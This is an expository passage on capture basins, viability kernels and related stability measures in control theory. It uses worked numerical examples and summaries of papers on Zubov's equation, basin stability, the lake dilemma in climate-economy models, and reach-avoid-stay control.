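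A single smooth policy may not reach the target from every state in the capture basin. Camilli, Grüne and Wirth (2005), in *Calculating the domain of attraction*, note that the basin of a stable equilibrium can always be stretched smoothly to fill the whole space. A basin in the plane therefore has no holes, but the set of states from which some control leads to the equilibrium can have them. Suppose a boat can sail in any direction on a very large lake, but its speed drops to zero as it nears a patch of weed. It can reach the harbour from everywhere except the weed, so this set has a hole. The basin of a smooth policy that makes the harbour stable has no hole, so the policy must fail from at least one state outside the weed. Behind the patch, boats on one side should go left and boats on the other should go right, and a policy that does this has to change direction abruptly somewhere in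 between.

A basin of attraction also includes states from which the system approaches the attractor without ever reaching it, whereas a capture basin includes only states from which the system can reach the target. With control, a system can reach a point that it would otherwise only approach. If the target in the main example is the single point 1, the uncontrolled system never reaches it from any other state, but a full push towards 1 takes the system through that point at a speed of 0.2. With control, the capture basin of the single point is (−0.209, 1.5], the same as that of the whole target.

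An evolution that reaches the target may not stay there. In the earlier example with K from 0.3 to 0.6, the capture basin is all of K, although every evolution passes through the target and leaves. An evolution that converges to an attractor, by contrast, must eventually remain within any given distance of it. Anyone who wants a system to reach a state and stay there should therefore choose a target that the system can remain in.

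Constraints on the path, such as the forbidden stretch between 0.4 and 0.6 in the first section, can shrink the capture basin but leave the basin of attraction unchanged.

The basin of a stable equilibrium is an open set, so a small enough change to a starting state in it leaves the state in the basin. Grüne and Zidani prove that this remains true in their setting when constraints are added. An evolution reaches the small ball by some finite time T and stays at least δ away from the forbidden region. Evolutions from nearby states stay close to it until T, so they also reach the ball and avoid the region. The argument fails at 1.5 in the main example because 1.5 is on the edge of K, at zero distance from the forbidden region. The capture basin includes 1.5 but not −0.209, so it is neither open nor closed.

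### Zubov's function

The equality theorem gives no method for finding the basin. A common approach uses a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every evolution nearby. Every state where the function is below a suitable level is in the basin, but the basin may contain many others, and it is often hard to tell how many. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution gives the whole basin.

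The idea is to charge the system for being away from the equilibrium. Let g(x) be a running cost that is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and add it up along the evolution from x to get the total cost V(x). If the system converges quickly enough, the total is finite. If it does not converge, the cost keeps accumulating without limit. So x is in the basin exactly when V(x) is finite. It is easier to compute v = 1 − e^(−V), which lies between 0 and 1. The basin is then the set where v < 1, and v satisfies

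∇v·f = −g·(1 − v)

with v = 0 at the equilibrium. Zubov's own equation has an extra factor that depends on the speed, which one can absorb into g.

For x' = x − x³ and the equilibrium 1, one can solve the equation by hand. Take g(x) = (1 − x²)² for x above 0 and g(x) = 1 for all other x. The solution is

v(x) = 1 − x·e^((1 − x²)/2) for x > 0, and v(x) = 1 for x ≤ 0

The function v equals 0 at x = 1 and is about 0.84 at 0.1, 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.55 at 2. It approaches 1 as x falls to 0 or grows without limit, but is below 1 at every positive x. The choice of g changes these values but not where v reaches 1.

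Camilli and colleagues extend the method to disturbances and controls. For disturbances, V is the highest total cost that any disturbance can cause. For controls, V is the lowest total cost that any control can achieve, and v < 1 exactly where some control brings the system to the equilibrium in the limit. In both cases v may have kinks, so they use a generalized notion of solution that allows them.

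Grüne and Zidani add constraints to the disturbed version through a second cost, h(x), which is zero at the equilibrium, grows without bound near the forbidden region and is infinite inside it. The value of a state is now the largest total, over all disturbances and all times t, of the running cost up to t plus h at the state reached at t. This value is infinite if any disturbance drives the state into the forbidden region, even for a moment. They prove that v is continuous on the whole state space, and that v < 1 exactly on the set of states from which every evolution converges and stays a positive distance from the forbidden region.

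In the undisturbed example, let the allowed states be those strictly between −0.5 and 1.5, and let h(x) be |x − 1| divided by the distance from x to the nearest forbidden state. At 1.4 this is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and it falls quickly as the system moves towards 1, so the largest total is at the start. This gives v(1.4) = 1 − e^(−4), or about 0.98, compared with 0.13 without the constraint. At 1.5 the value is 1, so the method leaves this state out. The set where a continuous function is below 1 is always open, which is why Grüne and Zidani chose an open set of allowed states.

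They tested the method on a system with two state variables and a disturbance of up to 0.03 in either direction, computing v first without an obstacle and then with a forbidden disc of radius 2. The computed function stayed continuous around the disc. Their second example has a control instead of a disturbance. It is the Brockett integrator, a standard model with three state variables and only two inputs:

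x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₂·u₁

The third variable changes only when the first does, so the controller has to coordinate the other two to bring it to zero, much as a driver combines forward and sideways movements to park a car. The evolution must avoid a cylindrical obstacle on its way to the origin. The grid had about 200,000 points, compared with about 30,000 for the two-variable system.

The discretized equation has the same defect that state c caused for reinforcement learning. At the equilibrium g is zero, so the equation reduces to v = v, which any number satisfies. Grüne and Zidani make the solution unique by replacing g in one of its two places with the larger of g and a small number ε. For small enough ε, this does not change the set where v < 1, whereas discounting makes that set too small. The grid itself still introduces errors.

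A neural network can replace the grid. In *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a network to satisfy the version of Zubov's equation for systems with disturbances.

### Constrained regions of attraction

The term "region of attraction" can refer to either set. It is usually a synonym for basin of attraction, but Henrion and Korda (2012), in *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems*, use it for the states from which some control brings the system into a target at a fixed time T without leaving a constraint set. They note that this set is also called a capture basin. They also treat the case where the system can reach the target at any time up to T and may then leave it again.

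The method can be pictured as spreading sand over the constraint set in a layer of thickness at most 1. Each grain moves as the system would under some control, and it must stay in the constraint set and be in the target at time T. The most sand that can be laid down this way equals the volume of the capture basin, because the sand can cover every state inside the basin at full thickness and none outside it.

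Three quantities describe the sand: how much starts in each region, how much ends in each region, and how much time it spends in each region under each control. The requirement that no sand appears or vanishes is a linear equation in these quantities, so finding the largest amount is a linear program. Every local optimum is therefore global, even when the system itself is nonlinear. The program allows mixtures of available velocities, which could make the set slightly larger. Henrion and Korda assume that these mixtures do not change the set's volume, which is true for any system without controls and for many with them.

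Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, which here searches for two functions, v(t,x) and w(x). The conditions are that

- v never increases along any permitted motion within the constraint set,
- v(T,x) is at least 0 on the target,
- w(x) is at least 0, and at least v(0,x) + 1.

If some control takes x₀ to the target, v is at least 0 when the trajectory arrives. Since v never increases along the trajectory, v(0,x₀) is also at least 0, and w(x₀) is at least 1. The set where v(0,x) ≥ 0 therefore contains the capture basin, and any state where v(0,x) is negative lies outside it. A reach-avoid certificate instead proves that states are inside the basin. Minimizing the integral of w over the constraint set makes the estimate as tight as possible.

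A computer searches for v and w among polynomials of a chosen degree, using semidefinite programming. Henrion and Korda prove that the excess volume tends to zero as the degree grows. They compared the result with the true set in three problems:

| Problem | Excess volume at each polynomial degree |
|---|---|
| Cubic equation, one variable | 31.6% (4), 3.3% (8), 0.9% (16), 1.5% (32) |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator, two variables | 49.3% (10), 19.7% (12), 11.1% (14), 5.7% (16) |
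| Double integrator, two variables and a control | 75.7% (6), 32.6% (8), 21.2% (10), 16.0% (12) |

The first two have no control, and their targets are small neighbourhoods of a stable equilibrium, so they are cases of the equality theorem, apart from the deadline of 100. The cubic equation is x' = x(x − 0.5)(x + 0.5), and the target is the interval from −0.01 to 0.01. Henrion and Korda give the true set as the closed interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Strictly, the set should exclude the two ends, which are equilibria, and the states within about 10⁻¹⁹ of them, which move too slowly to arrive by the deadline, but this makes no difference to the volume. The error rises slightly at degree 32, which is possible because a higher degree is only guaranteed to lower the total of w, not the volume of the estimated set.

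The double integrator is a cart on a line whose acceleration is the control, limited to 1 in either direction. The cart must be at rest at the origin after one unit of time. If it starts at rest, it can get there from up to 0.25 away by accelerating toward the origin for half the time and braking for the other half. Unlike in the first two problems, the target is a single point that the system reaches exactly.

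Their largest example, a double pendulum with motors, has four state variables. The fastest solver took 23.5 seconds at degree 6 and 2,029 seconds at degree 8. They had no true set to compare with the result. They also replaced the equations of motion with a polynomial approximation, so the result applies only to that approximation.

An outer estimate may contain unsafe states, so it cannot show that a state is safe. In *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems*, Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013) extract a polynomial policy from the outer estimate and then compute an inner estimate for the system under that policy. If the inner estimate contains the target, or the system can never leave the target, the system never leaves the inner estimate once it starts there.

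### How large is the basin?

Lyapunov methods are typically inefficient in high-dimensional systems and give conservative bounds on the basin, as *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes. One can avoid these problems by estimating how likely a state is to be in the basin instead of finding where the basin lies.

*How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) introduced *basin stability*, the probability that a system returns to its attractor after a random disturbance. Researchers estimate it by drawing many disturbed states at random, simulating each until it settles, and calculating the fraction that return. If half of 500 simulations return, the standard error is about 0.022, regardless of how many variables the system has.

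The traditional measure of stability is the rate at which very small disturbances die away. In x' = x − x³ this rate is the same at +1 and −1, since a small deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) at both. But if a disturbance moves the system to a uniformly random point between −0.5 and 1.5, the system converges to +1 with probability 0.75 and to −1 with probability 0.25.

Menck and colleagues used basin stability to explain why neural networks and power grids have surprisingly regular structures, which earlier work based on small disturbances had not accounted for. According to PIK, the Potsdam climate research institute where they worked, the synchronous state a grid needs has a far larger basin of attraction in more regular grids.

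A basin's size is a poor guide to how close the attractor is to the basin's edge. An attractor near the edge of a huge basin can have a basin stability close to 1, even though a small push in one direction is enough to move the state out of the basin. Basin stability also depends on which disturbances one samples.

Another weakness of basin stability is that, unlike the capture basin, it ignores the path the system takes back. In *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016) count only the disturbances from which the system returns in an acceptable way. In the example above, requiring the system to be back between 0.9 and 1.1 within 3 units of time lowers the probability from 0.75 to about 0.70, and a limit of 1 unit lowers it to about 0.45.

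Their first application is the Lorenz model of a fluid heated from below. The fluid turns in rolls, and the model has a stable equilibrium for each direction of turning. They simulated 15,625 starting states for each heating strength r and counted those from which the fluid settled without reversing direction. As r rose from about 14 to 23, basin stability stayed constant, but the constrained measure fell steadily because the fluid reversed direction before settling from more and more of the starting states. At r = 24.06 the irregular reversals become an attractor, and the basins of the steady rolls suddenly shrink. The fall in the constrained measure was a warning of this change, but it did not predict the value of r at which the change would occur.

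Viability theory includes deterministic systems without controls as a special case. Van Kan and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their measure from it because their systems have no controls and, more importantly in their view, are deterministic, whereas viability theory also allows random and other nondeterministic behaviour. Let K be the states on one side of the plane that separates the two directions of turning, and let the target C be a small region around the equilibrium that the system never leaves. By the constrained version of the equality theorem, their measure is then the share of disturbances that land in Capt(K,C). Limiting the return time gives a capture basin with a deadline. Allowing a few reversals, a variant they mention but consider unrelated to viability theory, would also become a capture problem if a count of reversals were added to the state, just as a clock is added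 for deadlines.

Their other application is a simple model of the carbon in the atmosphere, the oceans and the land, where people remove carbon from the land at a rate α. Below a critical rate of about 0.4, every evolution eventually returns to a state with vegetation, but some pass slowly by a global desert first. For disturbances that burn some of the vegetation, van Kan and colleagues required a return within 90 units of time. Basin stability stays at 1 until α reaches the critical rate, then drops to 0. The constrained measure starts to fall at about 0.02 and reaches 0 at about 0.31, where the vegetation still recovers after every such fire but always takes longer than 90 units.

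*Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) defines a measure that doesn't depend on an attractor. *Survivability* up to time t is the share of states in a desirable region from which the system stays there until t. For a system without controls, this measures the size of a viability kernel with a time limit. Survivability can differ completely from basin stability. If x starts at a random point between 0.2 and 0.8, its basin stability for +1 is 1, but its survivability in that interval is about 0.4 after one unit of time and 0 after two, because every evolution has risen above 0.8 by then.

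A penguin skiing down a mountain illustrates the difference between basin stability and survivability. From some starting points, it goes over a cliff and slides the rest of the way to the goal on its back. Basin stability includes these starting points because the penguin still reaches the goal, but survivability excludes them if the cliff is outside the desirable region.

For the carbon model, they required the carbon on land to stay above a margin throughout a simulation of 500 time units. Survivability fell as α increased, while basin stability stayed at its maximum up to the critical rate, which they place at about 0.35 instead of 0.4. The margin excludes the desert directly but doesn't limit how long recovery takes. The time limit of van Kan and colleagues excludes the desert only because evolutions that pass close to it happen to be slow.

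Survivability is also useful when the only attractor is the state to avoid. Hellmann and colleagues simulated networks of 16 model neurons that always end up firing in step, which they treat as a model of an epileptic seizure. Basin stability is uninformative here because every starting state leads to the same outcome. Survivability, the chance of avoiding synchrony for a given time, was low when the neurons had few or very many connections and much higher in between. If outside stimuli reset the neurons at regular intervals, survivability over one interval is the chance that they do not synchronize before the next stimulus.

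Power grids are another case where the path matters more than the destination, because protective controls switch on if a disturbance grows too large or lasts more than a few seconds. For linear models with flat-sided desirable regions, Hellmann and colleagues derive a lower bound on survivability that needs no simulation. They find that it depends strongly on the eigenvectors of the system (the directions in which a disturbance simply grows or shrinks) and not only on the rates of decay. For example, the systems

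x' = −x, y' = −2y

x' = −x + 10y, y' = −2y

have the same two decay rates. From x = 0 and y = 1, x remains at 0 in the first system. In the second it rises to 2.5 before it decays, which would violate a limit of 1 on x.

### Resilience as a return to the viability kernel

Basin stability and its two variants describe systems without controls, whereas Sophie Martin, Guillaume Deffuant and Justin Calabrese define resilience for systems that have them. Under their definition, a system is resilient to a disturbance if some control can afterwards return it to Viab(K), the viability kernel of the set K of desirable states, where it can then stay. The states from which this is possible form the capture basin of Viab(K). The path back is unconstrained because the disturbance may already have pushed the system out of K.

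In the main example, the viability kernel of K is [−0.209, 1.5], and the system can return to it from any state at or above −0.209. A push from 1 to 5 takes the system far outside K, but it returns after 0.27 units of time even if the controller does nothing. After a push from 1 to −0.3, the system is still in K, but no control can bring it back to the kernel or keep it in K for long. So whether a disturbance breaks the constraints is a poor guide to whether the system can recover from it. If leaving K does damage, one can also measure the damage done during recovery, for example by the time spent outside K.

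Recovery also requires being able to stay in K after re-entering it. Kittel and colleagues use the name *eddies* for regions where a society can repeatedly return to the desirable states but can never stay in them. The worst states, which they call *trenches*, are those from which a society can never reach the desirable states again.

When there are no controls, this definition reduces to the basin of attraction. Let K be a neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium, contained in the equilibrium's basin. The viability kernel of K contains every state close enough to the equilibrium, so it is also a neighbourhood inside the basin. By the equality theorem, the basin of attraction is exactly the set of states from which the system reaches the kernel.

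## When reaching a target and staying within limits conflict

In the main numerical example, x' = x − x³ + u with u between −0.2 and 0.2, if the system can reach the target C = [0.9, 1.1] from a state in K, it can do so without leaving K. Adding one constraint can change this.

### A forbidden band

Suppose the system must also avoid the states between 0.4 and 0.5. K then consists of two intervals, from −0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 1.5.

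| Starting states | Can it stay in K forever? | Can it reach C if K is ignored? | Can it reach C within K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.209 < x ≤ 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| −0.209 < x ≤ 0.209 | yes | yes | no |
| x = −0.209 | yes | no | no |
| −0.5 ≤ x < −0.209 | no | no | no |

Between −0.209 and 0.209, the controller can hold the system still. It can also push upwards at full strength and reach the target, but the system then spends about 0.18 units of time in the forbidden band. Every route to the target crosses this band because the state is a single number. Between 0.209 and 0.4, the upward drift is too strong to cancel, and the controller can only postpone the crossing. From 0.25, a full downward push delays entry into the band by about 1.9 units of time.

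The capture basin has shrunk to [0.5, 1.5]. Intersecting the set of states that can stay in K with the set of states that can reach C would wrongly include the states from −0.209 to 0.209 as well. From those states, the system can stay in K or reach C, but it can't reach C without leaving K, just as a shopper with 10 dollars can afford a 7-dollar book or a 6-dollar lunch but not both.

With fixed dynamics the intersection is correct, because a state has only one future. If some evolution stays in K and some evolution reaches C, they are the same evolution. Switching the control off in the example shows this. The system then stays in K from 0 and from [0.5, 1.5], it reaches C from every state above 0, and the intersection is [0.5, 1.5], where it does both. (The intersection with Viab(K) also requires the system to stay in K after it arrives. To get the capture basin itself, one intersects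 with Viab(K,C), which drops that requirement.)

The intersection also works when every evolution has to succeed. If every evolution stays in K until it reaches C, and every evolution reaches C, then every evolution does both. With the band in place, every evolution starting in [0.5, 1.5] obeys the limits, and every evolution starting at 0.9 or above reaches C. The absorption basin is therefore still [0.9, 1.5]. The intersection can fail only when it is enough for some evolution to succeed, because the evolution that stays within the limits may differ from the one that reaches C.

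### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met the same issue when they began to specify how programs should behave over time. Temporal logic, the notation they use, has an operator called "until". A run of a system satisfies "K until C" if it eventually reaches C and stays in K up to that moment. The capture basin is therefore the set of states from which some run satisfies "K until C".

If a run violates a *safety* property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A *liveness* property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of infinite runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For "K until C", the safety part is that the system does not leave K before reaching C, and the liveness part is that it eventually reaches C.

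The theorem concerns any continuation one could write down, whether or not a particular system can produce it. In the main example, a run that has fallen to −0.3 has not yet violated the liveness part, because one can write down a continuation that visits C, even though no control can produce it.

A single run satisfies "K until C" if and only if it satisfies both the safety part and the liveness part. The safety part can be satisfied from the starting states in Viab(K,C), and the liveness part from those in Capt(X,C), where X is the whole state space. The intersection of these two sets contains the capture basin but, as the band shows, can be much larger. One therefore cannot design for safety and for arrival separately and expect the two designs to combine.

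A deadline turns the liveness part into a safety property. For example, a run that must reach C within two units of time has failed for good if it hasn't done so by then. This is why adding a clock to the state, as in an earlier section, makes the capture basin and the viability kernel with target coincide.

### Shelters, glades and lakes

A controller at 0 in the banded example has to choose between never breaking the limits and eventually reaching the target. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by choices of this kind. They distinguish a system's *default dynamics*, which it follows when nobody intervenes, from its motion under management. They call desirable states "sunny" and the others "dark", and illustrate their scheme with a rowing boat on a river like the ducklings'.

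In the table below, K is the sunny region, and the default in the example is u = 0.

| Region | What can happen from there | In the banded example |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | the system stays in K forever without management | 0.5 < x < 1.5 |
| Glade | management is needed, and can bring the system to a shelter without leaving K | none |
| Lake | management can keep the system in K forever, or bring it to a shelter by leaving K for a while | −0.209 < x < 0.209 |
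| Remaining sunny upstream | management can bring the system to a shelter but cannot keep it in K | 0.209 < x < 0.4 |
| Backwater | management can keep the system in K forever but cannot bring it to a shelter | none |

When the shelter is the target, a lake is exactly the set that a careless intersection wrongly adds. A manager there faces the *lake dilemma*, which Heitzig and colleagues describe as a choice between "uninterrupted desirability" and "eventual safety". Staying in the lake avoids the dark but requires management forever, which leaves the system exposed if management ever stops. In the example, if the controller fails at 0.1, the system drifts up through the band and into the shelter. If it fails at −0.1, the system drifts down, and after about 0.76 units of time no control can bring it back.

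Heitzig and colleagues define the regions as open sets so that a tiny disturbance cannot push the system out of one. This matters at 0, an unstable equilibrium. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017), the final version of the study with the ducklings, instead defines the regions by viability kernels and capture basins. Under this definition 0 is a shelter, since without disturbances the system stays there forever. The controller can bring the system to 0 from anywhere between −0.209 and 0.209, so the lake becomes a glade. Kittel and colleagues note that the difference between the definitions usually doesn't matter for computed estimates, but here it determines whether a dilemma exists. The open version seems the better guide, because nobody can rely on a system to balance at 0 by itself.

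Heitzig and colleagues give an example of two plants that compete for a patch of land. Each alters the soil in its own favour, and plant 2 is twice as productive. The land is considered desirable if the plants together cover more than 65% of it. Under heavy harvesting, land with plant 1 alone settles at about 52% cover, which is too low. Halving the harvest raises this to about 79%, but only while the restriction lasts. Protecting plant 2 and harvesting plant 1 harder leads to a state with 79% cover that persists under heavy harvesting, but during the transition both plants grow poorly because the soil suits neither. If the required cover were 45%, land with plant 1 alone would become a second shelter and the restriction would be unnecessary.

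Another example is a fairground ride in the form of a pendulum, with angle θ and speed ω:

θ' = ω, ω' = −sin θ

The operator can add an acceleration of 0.6 in one direction only, and riders get sick if the speed exceeds 0.5. The operator can keep the ride almost upright with repeated short bursts of braking. To reach the hanging position, where it is safe without an engine, the ride must pass through a range of angles where gravity is stronger than the brake. Even if it enters this range almost at rest and brakes throughout, it leaves at a speed of about 0.99. The upright position is therefore in a lake. With a speed limit of 1, it would be in a glade, and the operator could bring the riders down without making them sick.

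Glades present a different dilemma, because a state that needs management may be more attractive than the shelter. In a carbon cycle model, Heitzig and colleagues find that halving the human removal of carbon from the land leads to a state with more carbon on land than the unmanaged state, but the system moves away from this state without management.

In a *time-unlimited* lake, management can keep the system in the lake for as long as anyone likes, as at 0 in the banded example, and so can postpone the choice between staying within the limits and reaching a shelter. In a *time-limited* lake, a system that stays within the limits must eventually leave the lake, and the only region it can then enter is a backwater. It can't enter a shelter or a glade, because then it could have reached a shelter without leaving K and would have started in a glade. So anyone who keeps avoiding the dark eventually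 loses the option of reaching a shelter.

### A lake in a climate and economy model

Kittel and colleagues apply this classification to the three-variable model for which they adapted Saint-Pierre's grid. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes, Y is yearly world output, and S is accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, measured by past production:

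A' = E − A/50

Y' = (β − θA)·Y

S' = R − S/50

Time is in years. Emissions E come from fossil energy, and R is the renewable energy produced. Energy demand is proportional to output. Fossil energy meets a share 1/(1 + (S/σ)²) of that demand, and this share falls as knowledge S accumulates. The basic growth rate β is 3% a year, and climate damage θA cancels it when A reaches 350, which corresponds to about 2 °C of warming.

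The desirable region again has A below 345 and Y above 40 trillion dollars, the output in 2000. Without management, the model has two long-run outcomes. In one, fossil fuels supply all energy, and the economy settles at A = 350 and Y = 48.4 trillion, just over the carbon limit. In the other, the green outcome, renewables take over, excess carbon disappears, and output grows forever. The shelter is the set of states from which the model reaches the green outcome without management and without crossing either boundary.

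If society permanently cut the growth rate β to 1.5%, a fossil economy would settle at A = 175 and Y = 24.2 trillion, which violates the output boundary instead. A growth rate of 2.7% gives A = 315 and Y = 43.5 trillion, which satisfies both boundaries. Society can achieve this rate by switching between 1.5% and 3%. The economy is then in the backwater, where the permitted subsidy for renewables is too weak to start an energy transition.

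Kittel and colleagues put the present at roughly A = 240, Y = 70 trillion and S = 500 billion gigajoules. At these values, production adds about 7 billion gigajoules to S each year and depreciation removes 10 billion, so knowledge shrinks by default. With the subsidy, production adds about 14 billion and knowledge grows slowly. The conflict arises because A meanwhile rises by about 5 a year and is only 105 below its limit.

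On Kittel and colleagues' grid, the present state is in a time-limited lake. Society can restrain growth and stay within both boundaries, which leads to the backwater, or promote renewables and reach the shelter after exceeding a boundary for a while. Combining the policies does not avoid the choice. They note that this result depends on the grid's resolution, and an analysis of the same model with deep reinforcement learning suggests that the present is in a glade. The glade is a thin layer next to the shelter, so a small numerical error could put a state on the wrong side of its edge. The regions are therefore better established than where the present lies among them. The model also leaves out most of the real economy and carbon cycle, and they chose it to test their method.

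They also varied the strength of the policies. A stronger subsidy enlarges the glade, so society can reach the shelter from more states without crossing the boundaries. If the lowest growth rate that society can choose is above about 2.95%, the fossil economy always settles above the carbon limit, and the backwater turns into an eddy. In the grid computation, this change occurs at about 2.8%, a difference they attribute to numerical inaccuracy.

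### After arrival

A shelter is a target in which the system can remain. The plain capture basin does not require the target to be a shelter. Fisac and colleagues describe two payoffs. The alternative one requires the system to stay in K after it reaches the target, but neither requires it to stay in the target.

Both stronger demands reduce to ordinary capture problems with a smaller target. Suppose first that the system must reach C and stay in K forever, before and after. The set of suitable starting states is

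Capt(K, C ∩ Viab(K))

If an evolution from x reaches C at time T and never leaves K, then x(T) is in Viab(K) because the evolution stays in K after T. The evolution has therefore reached C ∩ Viab(K) within K. Conversely, if an evolution from x reaches C ∩ Viab(K) within K, the controller can switch there to an evolution that stays in K forever, and the combined path reaches C and never leaves K.

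If the system must instead remain in C itself once it has arrived for good, the same argument gives

Capt(K, Viab(C))

The system may enter and leave C before it finally settles there. To compute the set of states from which it can settle in C, one first shrinks C to its viability kernel and then finds the capture basin of that kernel.

The two sets can differ from the plain capture basin and from each other. The table uses the main equation with three choices of K and C.

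| K | C | Reach C | Reach C, stay in K forever | Reach C, then remain in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | none | none |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | none |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

In the second row, the drift carries the system up through the target, and no control can stop it before it leaves the target at 0.7. It then settles near 1, which is still in K. This counts as success if the system only has to reach the target, as a courier has to reach a customer's address, but not if it has to stay there, as a parked car does.

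The alternative payoff in Fisac and colleagues fits the same pattern. The requirement to stay in K until the deadline has its own value function, which depends on the time left. One can compute that function first, then use it to define a moving target, the set of states in C from which the system can stay in K for the remaining time. Their method accepts moving targets, so running it twice gives the right set.

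### Certificates and learning for reaching and staying

Control engineers call the last demand in the table a *reach-avoid-stay* specification. One function can certify all of it. In the banded example with the control off, take V(x) = (x − 1)². V is at most 0.25 exactly on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and at most 0.01 exactly on the target. Along every evolution,

V' = −2x(1 + x)·V

which is at most −1.5·V when x is at least 0.5. So a system that starts in the interval never leaves it, enters the target within about 2.15 units of time, and never leaves that either. The true worst case is about 1.27.

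Such a function is a *Lyapunov-barrier function*, because it proves convergence as a Lyapunov function does and also proves that the system avoids forbidden states. A *converse theorem* shows the reverse, that such a function exists whenever the system succeeds. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020), by Meng, Liu and co-authors, proves a converse theorem for systems that must converge to a stable set while avoiding forbidden states. The function is smooth and covers every starting state from which the system succeeds, so in principle a single function can certify as much as two separate ones.

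For reach-avoid-stay the result is somewhat weaker and relies on a margin, because a system can meet the specification with no margin, for example by moving along the edge of the target forever, and then any disturbance makes it violate the specification. Meng, Liu and co-authors show by example that their statement is the strongest possible. *Lyapunov-Barrier Characterization of Robust Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications for Hybrid Systems* (2022) treats systems that jump as well as move continuously.

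For systems with controls, the converse theorem also requires that some policy without abrupt changes already achieves the task. The example of the boat and the patch of weed showed how much this condition can exclude. The theorems prove that a function exists but don't give a way to find it.

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for policies directly. In their *stabilize-avoid* problem, the system must settle in a desired region without ever violating the constraints. They express this as minimizing a cost J, which is high while the system is away from the region, subject to h ≤ 0, where h is the worst constraint violation on the path. Adding a penalty for violations to the cost instead would bring back the tuning problem of ordinary reinforcement learning.

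The banded example shows how large the penalty may have to be. Suppose the system starts at 0 and J is the distance to the target, added up over 10 units of time. A full upward push gives a J of about 1.05 but goes 0.05 deep into the band. Holding still gives a J of 9 and violates no constraint. If the penalty added to J is a multiple of the depth, pushing has the lower total unless the multiple exceeds about 159.

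The *epigraph form* avoids this choice. It introduces a number z, a budget for the cost, and scores each policy by

max{ h, J − z }

The score is at most zero only if the policy satisfies the constraints and stays within the budget z. The inner problem minimizes the score over policies for each z, and the outer problem finds the smallest z for which that minimum is at most zero. The pushing policy never qualifies, because its score is at least 0.05 for every budget. The policy of holding still qualifies once z reaches 9. Like the reach-avoid payoff, the score combines two requirements by taking a maximum, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing the other.

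So and Fan solve the inner problem with reinforcement learning and use a neural network to help with the outer one. They report more stable training than with methods that search for a saddle point, where one quantity is minimized while another is maximized. They test the method on problems ranging from toy examples to a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. The method does not remove the dilemma. At 0 in the banded example, every policy that reaches the target breaks a constraint, so the method can only pick the best policy that does not reach it.

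### Several targets in order

A task often consists of several reach-avoid problems in a row, and how the system completes one affects whether it can complete the next. Let K be the original interval from −0.5 to 1.5, without the band, and suppose the system must visit C₁ = [−0.4, −0.1] and then C₂ = [0.9, 1.1]. From 0, a controller can push the system down to −0.1 and then back up to C₂. A controller that aims for the middle of C₁, to be safely inside it, brings the system to −0.25. From there the system can only fall, so it cannot reach C₂.

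The remedy is to replace the first target, C₁, with C₁ ∩ Capt(K,C₂), which here is the interval from just above −0.209 to −0.1. If C₁ were [−0.4, −0.25], this intersection would be empty, and the system could reach either target from 0 but not C₁ and then C₂. So showing that the system can reach each target separately from the starting state doesn't show that it can reach them in sequence.

In terms of sets, this is the backward method of Chen and colleagues from an earlier section. Each task has its own target and constraint set, both of which may change with time, and the whole sequence has one deadline. For example, a courier might have to stay on public roads until they collect the parcel and inside a delivery zone afterwards.

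They also give a controller for the tasks. Here V, the value function for the remaining tasks, is at most zero when those tasks are feasible (the paper uses the opposite sign). Until the system reaches the revised target, the controller may use any input that keeps V from rising, whatever the disturbance does. The deadline keeps the system from waiting forever, as it could in a plain capture basin. At the deadline, V can be at most zero only if the system is in the revised target, so keeping V from rising ensures that the system arrives by then. The controller then switches to the value function for the tasks that remain.

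Usually many inputs satisfy the rule, so the method can serve other aims. For example, it can apply the permitted input closest to the output of a fuel-saving controller. It can also let V rise as long as V stays below a chosen negative level, which allows more inputs and keeps a margin. The proof that the controller works assumes that V is differentiable and that the inputs vary smoothly enough with the state. Chen and colleagues use generalized slopes where V has kinks, and they test the method on tasks including robot navigation and a spacecraft rendezvous.

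They extend it to temporal-logic requirements that can be confirmed as met after a finite time, such as "K until C" and combinations of such conditions. A finite automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them, can track how much of the requirement the system has met. Each route through the diagram to a final stage becomes a sequence of reach-avoid tasks. The method is sound, so any controller it finds satisfies the requirement, but it is not complete and may find none when one exists. It can miss a solution by committing to a route in advance. If a disturbance decides which of two acceptable routes stays open, as the current does for the leaf at the fork, a controller may be able to guarantee the requirement without being able to guarantee either route.

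## Describing a bounded purpose with a capture basin

So far an engineer or a modeller has chosen the target and the constraints. People also see purposes in systems for which nobody has specified these, such as a team building a house or a tree growing to its full height. Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, coined the term *optimizing system* for such systems. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any configuration in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even after perturbations.

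### Flint's optimizing systems

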